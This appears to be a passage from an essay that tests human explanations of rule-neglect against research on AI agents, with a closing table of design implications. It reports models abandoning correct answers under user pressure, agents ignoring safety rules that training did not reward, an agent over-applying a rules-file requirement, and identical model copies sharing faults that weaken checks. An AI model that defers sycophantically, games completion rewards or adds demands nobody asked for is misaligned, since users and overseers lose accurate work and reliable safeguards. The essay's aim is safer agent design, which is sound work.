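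A remedy can also work when the problem it was meant to fix is absent. Reminders help people who have forgotten something. Kutomanov describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which three models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while up to six requirements accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models hadn't lost the original requirements, which were still in the context, so the repetition probably helped by putting the scattered requirements in one place.

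### Explanations that need a body

People see fine print sharply only where they are looking, so a warning has to draw their eyes before it can have any other effect. A language model receives every token in its context without doing anything equivalent to looking.

Clutter still makes models less accurate. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models the same problems presented in different ways. Accuracy on maths word problems fell from 89.5 to 55.1 percent when they mixed the sentences of several problems together. Extra problems did more harm if they suggested a wrong operation or rule. But in puzzles about chains of relations, similar extra problems did no harm, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

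The advice to keep a warning clear of clutter therefore holds for these models, even though they do not process text visually. However, the models have only 4 to 14 billion parameters and were not given safety rules, so clutter may have a much smaller effect on a current agent.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a score that detects this kind of load from a model's internal activity. But steering that activity towards lower load raised results on two sets of questions about long documents by an average of only 0.42 points.

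Tiredness and boredom are poor explanations of agents' behavior. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends keeping a psychological concept's role in a theory and removing whatever presupposes a body or personal experience. For fatigue, that leaves a decline in performance with time on task that reverses after rest, but a pause alone does not improve an agent's performance.

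A good test should also respond only to what it claims to measure, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls discriminant validity. The Fatigue Index falls short because part of it tends to rise with text length.

Habituation across days can't explain why a model ignores a rule, unless saved notes or further training have carried the habit into the session. A company therefore has no reason to redesign its rules every month to stop the model from getting used to them.

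### Explanations that need a career or an aching back

First officers pointed out captains' deviations less than half as often as captains pointed out first officers' deviations. A junior pilot who objects risks being wrong in front of someone who can affect their career. That risk can't explain why language models often defer, because they have no careers. In an experiment by Basta and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure from a simulated user.

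When a model fails to object to a user's mistake, training is a likelier cause than embarrassment. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them. An airline can teach captains to welcome objections, but that kind of remedy doesn't change what a model has already learned. Telling a model to object more freely may only make it resist users whether they are right or wrong, as some of Basta and colleagues' instructions did.

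The effort of complying is harder to rule out as an explanation. A worker may skip safety goggles because the storeroom is across the yard. An agent is not put off by a walk, but an extra query adds a step to its task, and waiting for approval leaves the task unfinished. Whether economists' theories of attention apply also depends on whether the extra step or the wait is a burden to the agent.

### A theory of what people overlook

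Limited capacity is the strongest candidate for a shared cause. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats a person as a communication channel that can carry limited information from observation to action. In this theory, people can't process everything but can choose what to attend to (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*). A shopper might compare two prices carefully and never read the terms of sale.

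Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* models how a person chooses between options when studying them takes effort. The more effort it takes, the more the choice follows what the person already expected. A driver in a hurry who expects the road to be open will tend to act on that expectation.

Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, gives a simpler account of when a consideration drops out altogether. People replace most facts with a default, such as the usual price, and pay attention only where it matters enough. In the version with a linear cost, attention to one consideration is

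$$m = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\kappa}{B}\right)$$

Here $m$ runs from 0 (the person uses the default) to 1 (full attention), and $\kappa$ is the effort attention requires. The benefit, $B$, is larger if the fact varies a lot, should change the action a lot, and a wrong action does serious harm. The selection is mostly unconscious, so nobody has to calculate $B$.

Suppose a clerk shreds boxes of old files, and some boxes contain originals the company must keep. If a share $p$ of the boxes contain originals, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Let the stakes make $B = 100\,p(1-p)$, and let $\kappa = 1$. When half the boxes contain originals, $B$ is 25 and attention is 0.96. At 2 percent, $B$ is 1.96 and attention is 0.49. At 1 percent, $B$ is 0.99, and the clerk stops thinking about originals despite knowing the rule. If small print makes attention twice as hard, so that $\kappa = 2$, the clerk already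 stops at 2 percent.

The model thus predicts that people drop rare, hard-to-read constraints first and consider them again when the stakes rise. Some evidence supports partial attention. Gabaix cites a study in which people responded to taxes as if they noticed about 35 percent of them. One study estimates car buyers' attention to fuel prices at 72 percent, while another is compatible with full attention.

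### What would an agent be saving?

An agent can economise on attention only if ignoring a rule saves it something. A language model saves nothing by not reading the rule, because the network processes every token in the context anyway.

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) nevertheless calls a transformer's attention a special type of rational inattention, and *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) bases a safety measure on the mathematical connection between the two. The formulas look alike because Matějka and McKay's choice probabilities and attention weights are both exponentials divided by their sum. But Matějka and McKay's formula follows from a person weighing the effort of getting information against its value. Engineers built the attention formula into the network, so the resemblance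 doesn't show that a model is saving anything.

Written reasoning is a better candidate, because each additional token takes computation. But the agent often doesn't set its own reasoning budget. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), for example, set the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models to low, medium or high in its experiments.

Models may also learn to economise without such a setting. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked models which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but tended to use each observation to eliminate pairs when there were more. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use limited resources sensibly without being explicitly rewarded for it.

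The data don't fully support that conclusion. The models wrote more as the number of variables grew, and problem size explained little of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). They may have learned from worked solutions in their training data that elimination suits larger problems.

More thinking can also make models worse. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that accuracy fell at maximum effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a science test and for GPT-5.2 on a coding test. But in rational inattention theory, making information easier to process never harms the decision-maker, who can always decline to use it.

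The closest behavioural test is of a related theory, that context changes what people pay attention to. For example, someone buying jam as a treat cares more about quality and less about price than someone restocking a cupboard. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

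The theory also predicts that the choice shifts because cues make the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In the ten models that allowed this analysis, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and in 12 percent both sensitivities moved in the opposite direction. If scarce computation were the cause, larger models and longer reasoning should have weakened the effect of context, but neither did so reliably. For example, Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive to context as Gemma 4B.

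Sun and colleagues took their predictions about people from earlier research instead of testing people on the same questions, and none of the choices involved a rule. Their results still show how a team could go wrong in moving from the second step of the analogy to the third. When Chu and Huang stated the price of a check, most models bought too many checks, which is the opposite of inattention. A direct test would vary the price of looking up a rule and see whether agents stop looking up the rare, low-stakes rules first.

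Even so, the theory suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on whether the theory applies to language models. An inattentive person takes the default, so the default should be safe. The permission gate on deletions provides a safe default, whatever makes the agent overlook DATA.

### Do models have a human-like working memory?

Working memory is the ability to hold a few items in mind and use them, as when someone repeats a phone number while looking for a pen. A standard test is the n-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. In the stream K, T, K, the last letter is a match in 2-back but not in 1-back.

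*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's performance fell as $n$ rose from 1 to 3, and interpreted this as a capacity limit strikingly similar to that of humans. Some advice to keep lists of rules very short relies on the same comparison.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that at least part of the decline may come from misunderstanding the task rather than from limited memory. When told to do 2-back, the weakest models consistently did 1-back. Mid-performing models, including GPT-3.5, started correctly but drifted to an easier task as their errors accumulated.

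The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the right letter 99 percent of the time in 2-back. In 10-back it did so 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent after seeing worked examples of every level from 1-back up. (Its scores for merely saying "identical" or "different" were higher, but a third of the letters were matches, so a model that always said "different" would score 67 percent.)

Newer models do far better than people on such tests. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. All the models repeated 20 digits without error, while people averaged 6.88. The models scored near the maximum on all ten tasks, including n-back, and usually still did when told to imitate people with limited memories. The researchers had to restrict the models to a memory store with four entries to get more humanlike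 scores.

So the fact that people remember about seven items is no reason to limit a rules file to seven. But a model can have an item available and still misuse it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 older models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79 percent of lures, which are letters that match the letter one or three places back instead of two, but to 4 percent of other non-matches.

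These models could find the right letter. On the true matches they missed in 2-back, the most important parts of the attention mechanism favoured a neighbouring letter only 16 percent of the time. Sharpening attention raised $d'$ by a median of just 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. Gong concludes that the other letters interfere with the decision after the model has found the right one, much as in some theories of human memory. (The erasure required knowing which letter was the right one, so it is a test of the explanation and not a practical remedy.)

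Even interference works differently in people and language models. People can discard outdated information, so after a while further updates hardly hurt their recall. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models' recall keeps falling as updates accumulate. Kutomanov recounts that, in texts of equal length, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent with two changing items to below 5 percent with 46. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that models tend to keep old associations at the expense of new ones, whereas people usually lose the old ones first. A longer context window made no difference.

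For the online shop, this suggests removing text that competes with a rule instead of adding emphasis to the rule. If the user changes DATA halfway through a session, the harness should replace the old text, because an appended correction leaves both versions in the context. The team could also rename `shop_test` to `sandbox`, so that the name of the database the agent may empty looks less like `shop_live`. Nobody has tested either change on an agent's safety rules.

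### Causes that people lack or have in weaker form

Some training methods reward only task completion. Hu and colleagues write that DeepSeek R1's training rewarded correct final answers. If obeying a rule prevents success in 5 of 100 training tasks and the grader doesn't check the rule, a model that always ignores the rule receives five more rewards than one that always obeys it. A salesperson on commission has a similar incentive, but may also care about customers or fear dismissal.

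This would explain why the agents that Yang and colleagues studied often ran required checks but rarely refused a task. This is unproven, because the study didn't compare a model before and after such training.

Identical copies can fail together, which weakens a second check just as shared circumstances did on Spanair 5022. If each reader misreads one rule in ten, three independent employees all misread the same rule only once in 1,000 rules, but three perfectly identical copies all misread one in ten. Real copies fall in between because their output varies randomly. Employees who took the same course can share mistakes too, but a model update can change thousands of agents overnight. Similarity also helps, because a fault found in one copy is worth looking for in all of them, and better wording can help every copy at once.

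Agents can also apply a rule too literally. Codex CLI demanded a code for repeated requests in tasks that never mentioned one, because its rules file required it. Most people who read "keep this door closed" will open the door in a fire. People sometimes follow rules to the letter too, but often on purpose, as in a labour dispute. Making a rule more prominent is a poor remedy for overly literal compliance and may make it worse, so the rule's author needs to write down when the rule does not apply.

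| Explanation | Premise it needs | Status in agents | Consequence for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | The reader sees only part of the page at a time | False, since the model receives the whole context | Skip visual design, but keep related text together |
| Tiredness and boredom | Performance falls with time and recovers with rest | A pause changes nothing | Shorten the context instead of scheduling breaks |
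| Habituation across days | Earlier sessions change the reader | False, unless notes or training carry them over | Check saved notes instead of redesigning warnings |
| Embarrassment | Objecting has a social cost | No such cost is known, but models do defer | Test with both correct and mistaken users |
| Effort of complying | Compliance costs the reader something | No discomfort is known, but compliance can leave a job unfinished | Give the agent a permitted way to finish |
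| Rational inattention and sparsity | Ignoring a rule saves a cost | Unproven, and reading offers no saving | Make the default safe, which works regardless |
| Small working memory | The reader can hold only a few items | False for strong models on standard tests | Don't copy human limits on list length |
| Interference | Similar items disturb the decision | Shown in small models | Use distinct names and replace outdated rules |
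| Reward for completion | Training gives no credit for a justified stop | Plausible but not isolated | Count a justified stop as success |
| Identical copies | Agents and reviewers share the same faults | Likely within one model, to an unknown degree | Check with a program or a different model |
| Literal over-application | The agent follows the words beyond their purpose | Shown in some agents | State the rule's limits and test harmless cases |
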